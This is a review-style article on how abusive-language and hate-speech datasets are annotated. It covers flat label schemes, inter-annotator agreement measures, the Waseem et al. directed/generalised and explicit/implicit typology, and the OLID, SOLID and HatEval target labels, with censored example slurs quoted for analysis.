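# Annotation schemas for abusive language: from two axes to layered labels and implied meaning

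## Why a single label was not enough

Abusive language insults, demeans or threatens people. It includes personal attacks and hate speech, which attacks people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. Definitions of hate speech differ across platforms and studies. A large platform carries hundreds of millions of posts a day, too many for people to read, so researchers in natural language processing build software to find abusive posts.

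To build a detector, researchers usually collect posts and have people, known as annotators, give each one a label such as "hateful" or "not hateful". They then train a machine-learning model to match the annotators' labels as closely as possible, so that it can label posts nobody has read. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets of this kind and noted that nearly all detection systems depend on one. Large language models can now label posts from a written instruction alone, but somebody still has to define the labels, and researchers still need human labels to measure how often the model is right.

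An annotation schema is the set of questions, allowed answers and rules that annotators use to label a text. If the schema lacks a distinction, the labels lack it too, and a model cannot learn it from them.

### Collecting posts when abuse is rare

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Across eight languages, an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful. For the same day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, found 0.7%, partly because they also counted attacks on political groups. Such figures are low mainly because the great majority of posts are ordinary talk. Moderation explains little of this, at least in these studies, because both used a snapshot that captured each tweet about ten minutes after posting, and 80% of the hateful ones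 were still online five months later.

Researchers with the budget to label 20,000 posts will not use it on a random sample containing only 58 hateful ones. Instead, they search for slurs and hashtags, or collect posts from communities and users with a reputation for abuse. The datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed were 36.7% abusive on average, while the actual rate online is likely below 1%.

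The search terms used to collect posts shape the data. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) measures what keyword searches miss by counting the hateful posts without a known hate word as a percentage of those with one. A dataset gathered only by searching for hate words scores zero by construction. The paper's own dataset, which used no such filter, scored 14.6%. Label counts in this field therefore reflect the search method at least as much as they reflect how people abuse each other.

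### Three flat schemes

The best-known datasets of 2016 to 2018 used flat schemes, which give each text one label from a single list. In *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) sorted tweets into racism, sexism or neither. A tweet qualified as racist or sexist if it met any one of eleven criteria, such as using a sexist or racial slur, negatively stereotyping a minority, or defending xenophobia. They based the criteria partly on critical race theory. One of their search terms was #MKR, the hashtag of an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They labelled the tweets themselves and asked an outside annotator to review the labels.

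In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) thought that earlier work had confused hatred with swearing. Their labels were hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is intended to derogate, humiliate or insult its members, and they told their crowdworkers that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a text hate speech.

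Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018) studied the labels themselves in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*. Annotators first classified each tweet as normal, spam or inappropriate. For inappropriate tweets, they then picked one or more of five kinds: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive and cyberbullying. When 10 to 20 people labelled each of 88 inappropriate tweets, they mostly disagreed about the kind. The team dropped cyberbullying because annotators rarely chose it and because it by definition involves repetition, which a single tweet cannot show. They merged offensive and aggressive into abusive because annotators often confused the three. With the final labels of normal, spam, abusive and hateful, at least four in five annotators agreed on almost 70% of the test tweets. Founta and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the easier task, which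 is fair, since annotators no longer had to make distinctions they had disagreed about.

| Scheme | Labels and their shares | Tweets | How the team found them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | neither 68%, sexism 20%, racism 12% | 16,914 | slurs, hashtags and other terms |
| Davidson and colleagues | offensive 76%, neither 17%, hate speech 5% | 24,802 | words from a public hate-speech lexicon |
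| Founta and colleagues | normal 59%, spam 22.5%, abusive 11%, hateful 7.5% | about 80,000 | seven-eighths at random, the rest for negative tone and an offensive word |

We can learn little about Twitter from the differences between the rows. Sexism makes up a fifth of the first dataset partly because its creators looked for it among viewers of a cooking show. A few people also wrote much of the abuse, with nine users posting all 1,972 racist tweets.

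### Measuring agreement

Researchers judge a schema partly by whether two people who apply it reach the same answer. The plainest measure is percentage agreement, the share of posts on which annotators give the same label. With a rare label it flatters everybody, since two annotators who almost always answer "not abusive" will agree almost always. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, corrects for this:

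κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators read 100 posts. Both mark one post as abusive, each marks three more that the other does not, and both mark the remaining 93 as not abusive. They agree on 94 posts, so the observed agreement, p_o, is 0.94. Each annotator used the abusive label on 4% of posts. If they had assigned labels at random at that rate, both would have chosen "abusive" on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 of the posts and "not abusive" on 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.9232. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = 0.0168 / 0.0768, or about 0.22. If each annotator had marked half the posts as abusive, the same 94% agreement would have given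 a kappa of 0.88.

Tonneau and colleagues also had annotators mark scams and adult content. Raw agreement exceeded 97% for both, but average kappa across the eight languages was 0.71 for adult content and only 0.25 for scams, which are rare and harder to recognise.

Their figures are Fleiss' kappa, which extends the idea to any fixed number of annotators per post. Here p_o is the average share of annotator pairs who agree, and p_e is calculated from how often each label occurs overall. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to chance disagreement. It can handle missing labels, and on an ordered scale it can treat "mild" against "moderate" as a smaller disagreement than "mild" against "extreme". Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* argues that weighted coefficients like alpha may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa, but that the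 weights make a given value even harder to interpret. The 2026 Twitter study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for the choice between hateful, offensive and neutral, which it describes as moderate.

### The same message under different labels

Davidson and colleagues cite a tweet quoting a Kendrick Lamar line that begins "I call a b\*tch a b\*tch" as an example of one correctly labelled "offensive". They observe that their annotators generally treated racist and homophobic words as hateful but words that demean women as only offensive. Read literally, Waseem and Hovy's first criterion, the use of a sexist slur, would make the same tweet sexist and therefore hate speech. A model trained on both datasets would be given conflicting labels for tweets like this one. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues acknowledged the problem in *Understanding Abuse* (2017), writing that the field's annotation guidelines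 contradicted one another and that some of what counted as hate speech in the 2016 data was only derogatory or offensive elsewhere.

Another problem, besides conflicting definitions, is that a high kappa within one small team is weak evidence that outsiders would read the posts the same way, especially when one person reviews labels the others have already given. Waseem and Hovy reported a kappa of 0.84 between their own labels and their reviewer's. Waseem later published a second dataset that shared 2,876 tweets with the first. Mishra, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019) report in *Tackling Online Abuse* that the mean kappa between the two sets of labels was only 0.14.

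Contradictory labels also occur within a single dataset. In *On Analyzing Annotation Consistency in Online Abusive Behavior Datasets*, Awal, Cao and colleagues (2020) trained five classifiers on each of the three datasets, picked out the tweets that most of the classifiers got wrong, and found the most similar tweet to each in the same dataset. Similar tweets can warrant different labels, since one changed word can change the meaning, but some of the matches in Founta and colleagues' data were retweets of the same post. One such post, which demanded with a swear word that somebody "hire trans boys to play trans boys", is labelled once as hate and once as normal. Perhaps one annotator saw profanity next to a mention of a minority and another saw a complaint about casting, but the labels don't record the annotators' reasoning.

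### Scoring a detector

Researchers test a model by comparing its answers with the gold labels, which are the labels a dataset treats as correct, usually decided by majority vote. Precision is the share of the posts the model flagged that carry the label. Recall is the share of the posts carrying the label that the model flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low if either is low.

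Any average over classes can hide a failure on the rare one. If 50 of 1,000 posts are abusive, a model that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. Its F1 is 0.97 on the harmless class and 0 on the abusive class. Macro-F1, which averages the per-class scores with equal weight, is 0.49. The classifier of Davidson and colleagues had an overall F1 of 0.90, but its precision on hate speech was 0.44 and its recall 0.61, for an F1 of about 0.51. The hateful tweets it misclassified as harmless tended to contain no slurs or curses.

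Precision also depends on how common abuse is in the test data. A detector that catches 90% of abusive posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would have 98% precision on a dataset with 36.7% abuse, but only 21% on a stream with 0.29% abuse.

Newer models have not removed the difficulty. On the representative sample of tweets from Tonneau and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached high recall only at very low precision. The best conventional classifiers ranked hateful tweets near the top, but on average 38% of their top-scoring 0.5% were tweets that human annotators considered offensive but not hateful. Davidson and colleagues tried to draw this boundary between offensive and hateful language in 2017. Better models alone are unlikely to settle it, because human annotators agree only moderately on these labels.

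### What one label leaves out

The sentence "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" contains no slur, swear word or threat. It probably counts as sexism under Waseem and Hovy's scheme, because it stereotypes women as weaker candidates. Its most likely label is "neither" under Davidson and colleagues' scheme, since their annotators found even sexist slurs merely offensive, and "normal" under Founta and colleagues' scheme.

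If everyone chose "sexism", the label would identify the group, but only because this list has a category for it. It would not record that the sentence is about women in general, or that it insults them by implying they are less able, since standards would not otherwise have to fall. A rape threat would get the same label. Nor would the label show whether the writer meant the sentence or was quoting a colleague in order to object. Waseem and colleagues objected that research had grouped different kinds of abuse under a single label, so models had to find a common pattern in texts that had little in common. They proposed labelling separately whom the abuse addresses and how explicit it is.

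In a flat schema, annotators choose one label from a single list. In a multi-dimensional schema, they answer several questions independently, so a post can be mild and explicit, or severe and implicit. For *Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (2019), Ousidhoum and colleagues collected separate labels for hostility, directness, the attribute under attack, the target group and the annotator's own feeling about the tweet. In a hierarchical schema, annotators reach a question only if they answered an earlier one in a certain way. The data for OffensEval 2019, a public competition in detecting offensive tweets, was labelled first for whether a tweet was offensive, then for whether an offensive tweet had a target, and then for whether that target was an individual, a group or something else. Founta and colleagues also used a hierarchical schema in their trial rounds before they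 flattened it.

Both alternatives to a single label have drawbacks. Five independent questions with three answers each allow 243 combinations, most of which will be rare or absent in a few thousand posts. Vidgen and Derczynski warn that so many combinations can make the classification task intractable, and that a finer schema helps only if annotators can apply it consistently. A hierarchy spares annotators pointless questions about harmless posts, but every later answer depends on the first. An annotator who decides that the sentence about hiring women is not offensive never reaches the question about its target.

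## The two-axis typology of Waseem et al.

Waseem and colleagues presented their alternative to the flat list in August 2017, at the first Workshop on Abusive Language Online in Vancouver. At the time, researchers treated cyberbullying, trolling, hate speech and offensive language as separate problems with separate datasets, although the problems overlapped. The paper's central claim is that the differences between these tasks come down to two questions about an abusive text:

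1. Is it directed at a specific individual or entity, or at a generalised group?
2. Is the abuse explicit or implicit?

The answers give four cells, which the paper fills with examples from earlier studies. The table has one from each.

| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Directed** | "Go kill yourself" | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| **Generalised** | "who cares about another dead n\*\*\*\*r?" | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

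### What the cells contain

Directed abuse identifies its target by name, username or pronoun. The target can also be an "entity", meaning a particular organisation or community. Generalised abuse is about a whole category of people, such as an ethnicity or a sexual orientation. Waseem and colleagues take this distinction from sociology and expect it to show in the language, so that a model could learn it.

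Waseem et al. define explicit abuse as language that is "unambiguous in its potential to be abusive", such as a text containing a racial slur. Such a text is only potentially abusive because friends, and members of the group a slur insults, sometimes use it casually. Implicit abuse does not look abusive at first, because the writer uses sarcasm or ambiguous terms, or avoids hateful words.

The paper compares this second axis to the distinction, made famous by the French critic Roland Barthes, between denotation, the literal meaning of a word, and connotation, the associations a society attaches to it. The comparison works well for code words. "Skype" denotes a program for making calls, but users of some forums wrote it in place of a slur for Jews. The comparison works less well for sarcasm. Another of the paper's examples praises somebody's "breathtaking" intelligence. No word in it has a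 hidden association, so to recognize the sarcasm the reader has to know that the comment was a reply to a beauty pageant contestant's poor answer.

"We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" belongs in the generalised, implicit cell.

Cyberbullying and trolling both belong in the directed row, because cyberbullying has individual victims and trolling is aimed at online communities. Hate speech spans both rows and both columns. The paper's directed and explicit examples include a tweet that directs ethnic and homophobic slurs at a user, telling him to go back across the border. Its generalised and implicit examples include "Gas the skypes". A dataset with a single hate speech label may therefore contain texts from all four cells.

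However, two questions are too few to tell all these tasks apart. Dadvar, Trieschnigg and de Jong, in *Experts and Machines Against Bullies*, define cyberbullying as an aggressive, intentional act, repeated over time against a victim who cannot easily defend themselves. The typology would put a single insult from a stranger in the same cell as the hundredth from a classmate. The two questions also don't establish whether a text is abusive. Waseem and colleagues say they are not trying to settle the definitions, so two teams could adopt the typology and still disagree about which posts to sort with it.

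### The advice on annotation

The paper reports no dataset or experiment of its own, so the quality of its advice depends on the earlier studies it draws on. It mainly recommends that annotators mark targeted and generalised abuse separately, so that researchers can model each one. Annotators for OLID, the dataset behind OffensEval 2019, later answered a question about the target, and AbuseEval added one about explicitness. The paper also advises researchers to watch for social biases that lead annotators to disregard some kinds of abuse, and to publish their guidelines, because many studies barely described how they had labelled their data.

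Waseem et al. recommend expert annotators for implicit abuse, arguing that they tend to label more accurately. The recommendation rests on Waseem (2016), *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, in which feminist and anti-racism activists labeled 6,909 tweets and crowdworkers then labeled the same tweets. The crowdworkers, by majority vote, found racism in 5.8% of the tweets, and the activists found it in 1.4%. Classifiers using character sequences reached an F1 of 91 on the activists' labels and 86 on the crowdworkers'.

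That gap is weak evidence that the activists' labels are more accurate. Each classifier was scored against labels from the group that had trained it, so the result shows only that the activists' labels were easier to predict. The activists marked 84% of tweets "neither", compared with 72% for the crowdworkers, and this imbalance alone could explain the gap. The study's baseline, whose figures match labelling every tweet "neither", scores 78 on the activists' labels and 71 on the crowdworkers'. The activists could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and Waseem did not test implicit abuse separately. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) cites the same study as a case of two groups disagreeing systematically on a subjective question, which often has no single right answer. On that reading, a dataset labelled by activists reflects their view of hate speech,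 which its makers may want but should state.

Waseem and colleagues also report that Davidson and colleagues found detailed guidelines helpful, while Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, did not. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Ross and colleagues tested a definition of a few lines, not detailed guidelines. They asked 56 people about 20 German tweets on the refugee crisis and showed 25 of the people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. The definition changed opinions but did not consistently improve agreement. Those who saw it wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% in the other group. Ross and colleagues concluded that raters need more detailed instructions.

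### The advice on features

Classifiers in 2017 mostly relied on features, measurable properties of a text that researchers chose in advance. Waseem and colleagues matched features to each side of their two axes.

Waseem et al. suggest identifying the target of directed abuse through usernames, proper nouns, and software that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Syntax can then link an insult to its target. Dadvar and colleagues had some success with a crude version of this when looking for bullies among YouTube users. Their most useful features included the number of second-person pronouns and whether a swear word followed such a pronoun within a few words.

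For generalised abuse, the paper recommends studying the vocabulary used against each target group separately, since the words used to abuse trans people differ from those used to abuse Latin Americans.

Lexicons, or lists of abusive words, can help detect explicit abuse, although Waseem et al. warn against relying on a word's presence alone. Tulkens, Hilte and colleagues (2016) tested this approach in *A Dictionary-based Approach to Racism Detection in Dutch Social Media*. They built a dictionary of racist and related neutral terms from comments on two Belgian Facebook pages, and their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.46 on racist comments. They concede that their method would flag a sentence about somebody's brother hating the North African brown rice they had cooked.

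Waseem and colleagues are most tentative in their advice on implicit abuse. Character n-grams, or short runs of letters, still match when a writer respells a word. Word embeddings represent a word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it, but Waseem and colleagues doubted that these could capture the abusive use of "skype", because its ordinary meaning is so much more common. They also suggested using information about the people involved. Mishra and colleagues report that adding users' gender raised F1 on Waseem and Hovy's tweets from 73.89 to 73.93, while adding data on followers and activity raised it by about three points. Even the larger gain should be treated with caution, because so few people wrote the racist tweets that a model can learn to recognise those users rather than racism.

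Modern language models learn their own features and represent a word differently in each context, so this part of the paper is now mainly of historical interest. The advice about labels remains more relevant, because a model's makers still have to decide what it should detect.

### Is directed abuse easier to label?

Annotators in a 2013 cyberbullying study agreed 93% of the time, while studies of harassment, offensive language and hate speech reported kappas of roughly 0.60 to 0.80. Waseem and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from directedness, a claim that evidence could test. Cyberbullying has a victim whom annotators can identify, which makes it easier to decide whether a statement is abusive.

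The idea is plausible, but these numbers don't support it, because 93% is raw agreement, not a kappa. If each annotator had marked a tenth of the posts as bullying, 93% agreement would be a kappa of 0.61. Dadvar and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2013 study, later reported both measures for a different task. Two graduate students judged whether each of 3,825 YouTube users was a bully, and they agreed on 93%, with a reported kappa of 0.78, though the counts in the paper imply a kappa nearer 0.72. Both values fall within the range cited to show how much harder hate speech is to annotate.

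Other cyberbullying studies report lower agreement. Van Hee, Lefever and colleagues (2015), in *Detection and Fine-Grained Classification of Cyberbullying Events*, obtained a kappa of 0.69 for whether a Dutch post on the question-and-answer site Ask.fm was part of a bullying event, but 0.19 for the category that covers curses and exclusion. That category includes "Just kill yourself", which is nearly identical to the typology's first example of directed, explicit abuse. The annotators may well have agreed that such posts were abusive and disagreed only about which category to use, but choosing the category was still difficult even with an identifiable victim.

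Researchers also agreed less about what cyberbullying is than Waseem et al. assumed. Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter (2020), in *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced*, found that researchers used varying definitions and that some published none. Where agreement was reported for the earlier datasets they reviewed, it was between 0.50 and 0.59. Their own annotators, who could read the whole thread around each tweet, reached a kappa of only 0.18 on whether a tweet was cyberbullying. Under 1% of the tweets qualified, and this rarity probably lowered the kappa. Rarity cannot explain the kappa of 0.23 on whether the language was aggressive, because about three-quarters of the tweets were labeled aggressive.

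The range given for the other tasks is also unreliable. The paper cites Ross and colleagues, but their alphas ran from 0.18 to 0.29 among survey participants and reached only 0.38 among the researchers. Waseem's crowdworkers had a kappa of 0.57. Bretschneider and Peters reported kappas of 0.68 to 0.78 in *Detecting Offensive Statements towards Foreigners in Social Media*, but they left out every comment that both annotators considered harmless, so their figures are not comparable with the others. Some of these corrections support the argument, since they make hate speech look harder to label than the paper claimed. But the studies differ in language, annotators, definitions and how common the abuse was, and any of these could affect agreement more than directedness does.

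A fairer test would ask the same people the same questions about both kinds of abuse. ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) came close in *Hate Lingo*, where they applied the directed and generalised labels to hate speech and had crowdworkers check 2,000 tweets. The crowdworkers confirmed that the target was an individual in 94.3% of the directed sample and a group in 87.5% of the generalised one. The higher figure for directed tweets fits Waseem and colleagues' prediction, but nearly all of those tweets had passed a filter that required a username, a second-person pronoun and a known hate term, so the filter had selected easy cases. The crowdworkers also recognised generalised tweets as hate speech almost as often as directed ones (95.6% against 97.8%), and this comparison is closer to the question Waseem and colleagues raised than the one about targets.

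ElSherief and colleagues also found that directed hate was angrier and more informal, with more name-calling, while generalised hate had more religious terms, words of quantity such as "million", and words about killing. These differences give some support for treating the two separately. But religion is prominent in large part because of where the tweets came from. Of the 2,543 generalised tweets, 1,444 concerned religion, and by the paper's counts roughly nine in ten of those must have come from Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

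Mishra and colleagues repeat the 93% argument and add that 85% of the disagreements in Waseem and Hovy's annotation concerned sexism, which they call typically generalised and implicit. But sexism made up over 60% of the abusive tweets in that dataset, so it would have produced most of the disagreements anyway. Its share of the disagreements could be higher than its share of the tweets because it is generalised, because it is implicit, or because of something else particular to sexism.

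### Cases that strain the axes

When someone directs a racial slur at one person, the message attacks that person and demeans everyone the slur covers. The first question makes annotators choose between the two. Waseem et al. and ElSherief et al. both classify such tweets as directed, so the label doesn't show that the abuse was racial. Asking separately whether a text attacks a particular person and whether it attacks a group would avoid this.

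The term "entity" is also vague in borderline cases. Bretschneider and Peters found that 24% of the offensive statements on the Facebook page of Pegida, a German anti-Islam movement, were aimed at foreigners, 34% at the government and 17% at the press. A named newspaper is clearly an entity. "Journalists" is a category of people, though not the kind the typology was meant to cover, and "the press" could be either an entity or a category.

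Waseem and colleagues describe the other axis as the degree to which abuse is explicit, but their table has only two columns, explicit and implicit. "Gas the skypes" is in the implicit column, although the call to violence is open and only the victims are in code. Tulkens and colleagues describe a similar case, a comment that translates as "Throw those lice carriers out!" One annotator called it racist, but the other did not because it names no ethnicity, nationality or religion. Both could see the insult but had to infer the group it targeted. An insult and its target can each be explicit or implicit, so one label for the whole text is ambiguous.

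Explicitness also depends on the reader. In the same Belgian data, an annotator from the Netherlands took *zwartzak*, literally "black sack", for a slur based on skin colour. It is Flemish slang for a collaborator with the German occupiers in the Second World War.

### What the two axes leave out

The typology does not measure severity, so "Gas the skypes" and the remark about mowing lawns share a cell, although the first calls for mass murder and the second is a stereotype. Two of the datasets the paper cites had already measured it. Bretschneider and Peters graded offensive statements as 1 or 2, and Van Hee and colleagues scored posts from 0 to 2 for harmfulness, with physical threats and incitement to suicide at the top.

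The same two remarks are about different groups, but the label "generalised" does not record which group each one attacks. Following the paper's own advice to study the vocabulary used against each group requires that information.

The typology also omits intent. The question about Brendan's beauty salon could be a friend's joke or the latest in a series of taunts, depending on who wrote it and what came before.

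Finally, an annotator who labels a remark "implicit" records that the reader has to infer something, but not what. Two annotators could give the lawn-mowing remark that label for different reasons, one because it suggests that a whole people is fit only for menial work, the other because "come north" seemed to hint at illegal immigration. Their labels would still count as agreement when kappa is calculated.

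## Who is attacked: labelling the target

Waseem and colleagues wanted annotators to record whether abuse was directed or generalised, but left others to build the dataset. In *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (2019), Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues presented one, the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), made up of 14,100 English tweets. They expanded the question about the target in Waseem and colleagues' typology, dropped the one about explicitness, and added an opening question about whether the tweet was offensive at all.

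### OLID's three levels

Annotators answer up to three questions about each tweet:

1. Level A: Is it offensive? Insults and threats count, whether open or veiled, and so does any swearing.
2. Level B: Is the offence targeted? An insult or threat aimed at someone or something is targeted, while general swearing is not.
3. Level C: Is the target an individual, a group or something else?

Only offensive tweets reach level B, and only targeted ones reach level C, which labels the target as an individual, a group or "other". An individual can be a celebrity, a named person or an unnamed participant in the conversation. A group is a set of people seen as a unit because they share an ethnicity, gender, sexual orientation, political affiliation, religion or other characteristic. "Other" covers organisations, situations, events and issues.

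A tweet in which the writer swears about the worst experience of their life is labelled untargeted at level B, so it gets no level C label. "What is wrong with these idiots?" is labelled "group" at level C, although nothing in the tweet shows what the idiots have in common.

Waseem and colleagues grouped named organisations with individuals, because an attack on either has a specific victim. OLID instead gives an insult to the NFL the same label as insults to events and issues, which have no victim. In *Introducing CAD*, Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) later objected to a similar category, abuse directed at concepts, because such posts may be better understood as legitimate criticism.

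### How each question thins the data

| Tweets | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13,240 | 860 |
| Offensive | 4,400 | 240 |
| Offensive and targeted | 3,876 | 213 |
| Aimed at an individual | 2,407 | 100 |
| Aimed at a group | 1,074 | 78 |
| Aimed at something else | 395 | 35 |

Two-thirds of the training tweets drop out at level A. Few drop out at level B, so a model has only 524 examples of untargeted swearing to learn from. "Other" makes up 3% of the training set. Zampieri and colleagues chose their search terms to keep the share of offensive tweets at around 30%, and a random sample would have left far fewer tweets at every level.

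Those search terms also affected who the targets were. After a trial round, the team dropped "they are", because only 5.9% of the tweets it found were offensive, but kept "you are", "she is" and "he is", which probably find more tweets about individuals. Half of the tweets came from political searches such as "MAGA", "antifa", "liberals" and "conservatives". OLID is therefore poor evidence of how often people on Twitter insult individuals rather than groups, and many of its targeted groups are probably political.

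### How far annotators agreed

The paper reports a high Fleiss' kappa of 0.83, but only for level A and from a trial round in which five annotators labelled 21 tweets. It gives no kappa for the target.

Agreement looks weaker in the main annotation. Two crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and Zampieri and colleagues counted them as agreeing only if their answers matched at every level, which happened for about 60% of tweets. For the rest, a third crowdworker labelled the tweet and the majority vote decided.

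Each tweet falls into one of five categories: not offensive, untargeted, individual, group or other. Two people choosing among these at random, at the rates found in the final training labels, would agree on 49% of tweets, mostly because both would often choose "not offensive". On that assumption, 60% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.2. This calculation is rough, since the crowdworkers may have used the labels at different rates. The 60% figure also doesn't show at which level the pairs disagreed, and many may have disagreed at level A, before reaching the question of the target.

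### Detecting the target

For each level, Zampieri and colleagues trained a support vector machine that used only the individual words in a tweet, and two small neural networks. The best network reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 at level A, 0.69 at level B and 0.47 at level C. At levels B and C the models were given only tweets that annotators had assigned to that level, so these scores leave out mistakes carried down from the level above.

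Both networks had an F1 of 0 on "other". The support vector machine scored 0.05, which is consistent with one correct answer among the 35 test tweets with that label. A zero on one of three classes caps macro-F1 at 0.67. The researchers attribute the low scores to the small number of examples and the mix of targets the label covers. More data would not remove the second problem, because insults to a company and to a gun law may share no wording.

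OffensEval 2019, a task in SemEval, an annual series of language-processing competitions, then used OLID as its data. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *SemEval-2019 Task 6*, report that 115 teams submitted results. The best macro-F1 was 0.829 at level A, 0.755 at level B and 0.660 at level C. The winning systems at levels A and C used BERT, a language model Google had released the year before. The level C winner must have classified some of the "other" tweets correctly, since it would otherwise have needed near-perfect scores on individuals and groups to reach 0.660.

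A team that had come 76th at level A won level B with hand-written rules and a keyword filter. This may mean that keywords are good at separating swearing from insults, but the test set had only 27 untargeted tweets, so a few lucky guesses could have moved a team several places.

### Nine million more tweets

To get more examples for the lower levels, Rosenthal, Atanasova and colleagues (2020) used models to label the tweets in *SOLID*. They collected 12 million tweets by searching for common words such as "the" and "of", which avoids OLID's bias towards political topics. They trained four models on OLID, ranging from a simple count of the words that go with each label to BERT, and used all four to score nine million of the tweets. Each published label consists of the average score and a measure of how much the four scores differed. Only tweets that all four models classified as offensive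 went on to level B, and only those that the models scored as likely to be targeted, without the scores differing too much, went on to level C.

The extra data helped most where OLID had few examples. On OLID's test set, adding SOLID raised BERT's macro-F1 from 0.687 to 0.729 at level B and from 0.589 to 0.643 at level C. At level A, where BERT already had plenty of examples, the score fell from 0.816 to 0.809. But only 7,043 of SOLID's nine million tweets had the label "other".

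The models also seem to have reproduced OLID's proportions. They classed 21% of the tweets that reached level B as untargeted. In a separate test set that the researchers labelled by hand, 48% of the offensive tweets were untargeted, compared with 12% in OLID's training data. The models classed 80% of targets as individuals, while the hand-labelled share was 68%. Neither set is a fair sample of offensive tweets, because the models selected nearly all of them and are best at detecting swear words. Still, the gaps suggest that models trained on OLID overestimate how many offensive tweets have a target and how many of those targets are individuals.

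SOLID supplied the English data for OffensEval 2020, which Zampieri, Nakov and colleagues (2020) extended to Arabic, Danish, Greek and Turkish in *SemEval-2020 Task 12*. Those four languages had labels for level A only, so only the English data had labels for targets, the new part of the schema. According to *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), annotators for HASOC 2019, a contest from the year before, had already marked offensive posts in Hindi, German and English as targeted or untargeted, and had chosen between hate, offence and profanity in a separate question.

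| Level | OLID's best baseline | Best in 2019 | Best in 2020 (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: offensive or not | 0.80 | 0.829 | 0.920 |
| B: targeted or not | 0.69 | 0.755 | 0.746 |
| C: type of target | 0.47 | 0.660 | 0.715 |

The 2020 test tweets were easier, which probably explains the higher scores at level A better than SOLID's size does. The organisers suggest that size explains the higher scores at both levels A and C. But Rosenthal and colleagues found that, at level A, BERT trained on OLID alone already scored 0.922 on SOLID's test set, and that adding SOLID to the training data raised this only to 0.923. A list of 22 swear words scored 0.936 on the tweets that were easy for the four models. On the hard ones, it scored 0.580, slightly better than BERT.

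When five of the researchers labelled 48 tweets, their agreement fell from 0.988 at level A to 0.818 at level B and 0.630 at level C. These figures are given as Fleiss' kappa in the contest report, but the formula in the SOLID paper is for plain agreement. If the paper is right, and if the 48 tweets resembled the rest of the hand-labelled set, the kappas would be about 0.6 for level B and 0.2 for level C. Agreement fell partly because a tweet can insult both a person and a group, and the annotators had to choose one.

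### Which group?

OLID's label "group", like the typology's "generalised", does not record which group a tweet attacks, so researchers cannot use it to check whether a detector misses abuse of Muslims more often than abuse of women.

One solution is to fix the groups in advance. *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019) describes HatEval, a contest held alongside OffensEval, for which 19,600 English and Spanish tweets about women or immigrants were collected. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was hateful towards the group. If it was, they marked whether it targeted a specific individual or people in general, and whether it was aggressive.

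In the English training data, 65% of the hateful tweets about women were aimed at an individual, compared with 6% of those about immigrants. In the Spanish data, the figures were 88% and 14%. Misogyny may well be more personal than xenophobia, since people quarrel with women they know or follow and complain about immigrants as a group. But the search terms used to collect the tweets would have produced some of this difference anyway. The most frequent terms included "b\*tch" and "hoe" for women, which people use to insult someone directly, and "migrant" and "refugee" for immigrants.

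Whatever the cause, this pattern makes the label a weaker test of what a model understands. In the English test set, guessing "individual" for every hateful tweet about women and "general" for every hateful tweet about immigrants would be right 89% of the time.

HatEval ranked systems on this part of the task by exact match, the share of tweets with all three labels correct. No English system beat a baseline that labelled every tweet harmless. The best system scored 0.570, while the baseline scored 0.580 because 58% of the test tweets were harmless and had no further labels to get wrong. This result reflects the measure as much as the systems, because exact match gives no credit for recognising hate speech if the target or the aggressiveness is wrong. On macro-F1, several systems scored far above the baseline.

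*Multilingual and Multi-Aspect Hate Speech Analysis* (Ousidhoum et al.) labels the attribute under attack, such as gender, separately from the target group, such as women. Researchers can therefore compare all attacks based on gender or look only at attacks on women. The dataset has 5,647 English, 4,014 French and 3,353 Arabic tweets. Agreement across its labels was only 0.15 in English, 0.24 in French and 0.20 in Arabic, but these figures include more subjective labels, such as the annotator's own feelings about the tweet, so agreement on the target may have been higher.

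Annotators could pick only one attribute and one group, so they could not record both religion and gender for a tweet that attacks Muslim women. Zaghouani and Biswas (2025), in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, let annotators give an offensive tweet several targets, including religion, gender, politics, ethnicity and origin. For their 10,000 tweets, they report agreement of 0.86 on whether a tweet is offensive and 0.71 on its targets, so allowing several targets need not make annotation inconsistent.

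### Is an insult to a group hate speech?

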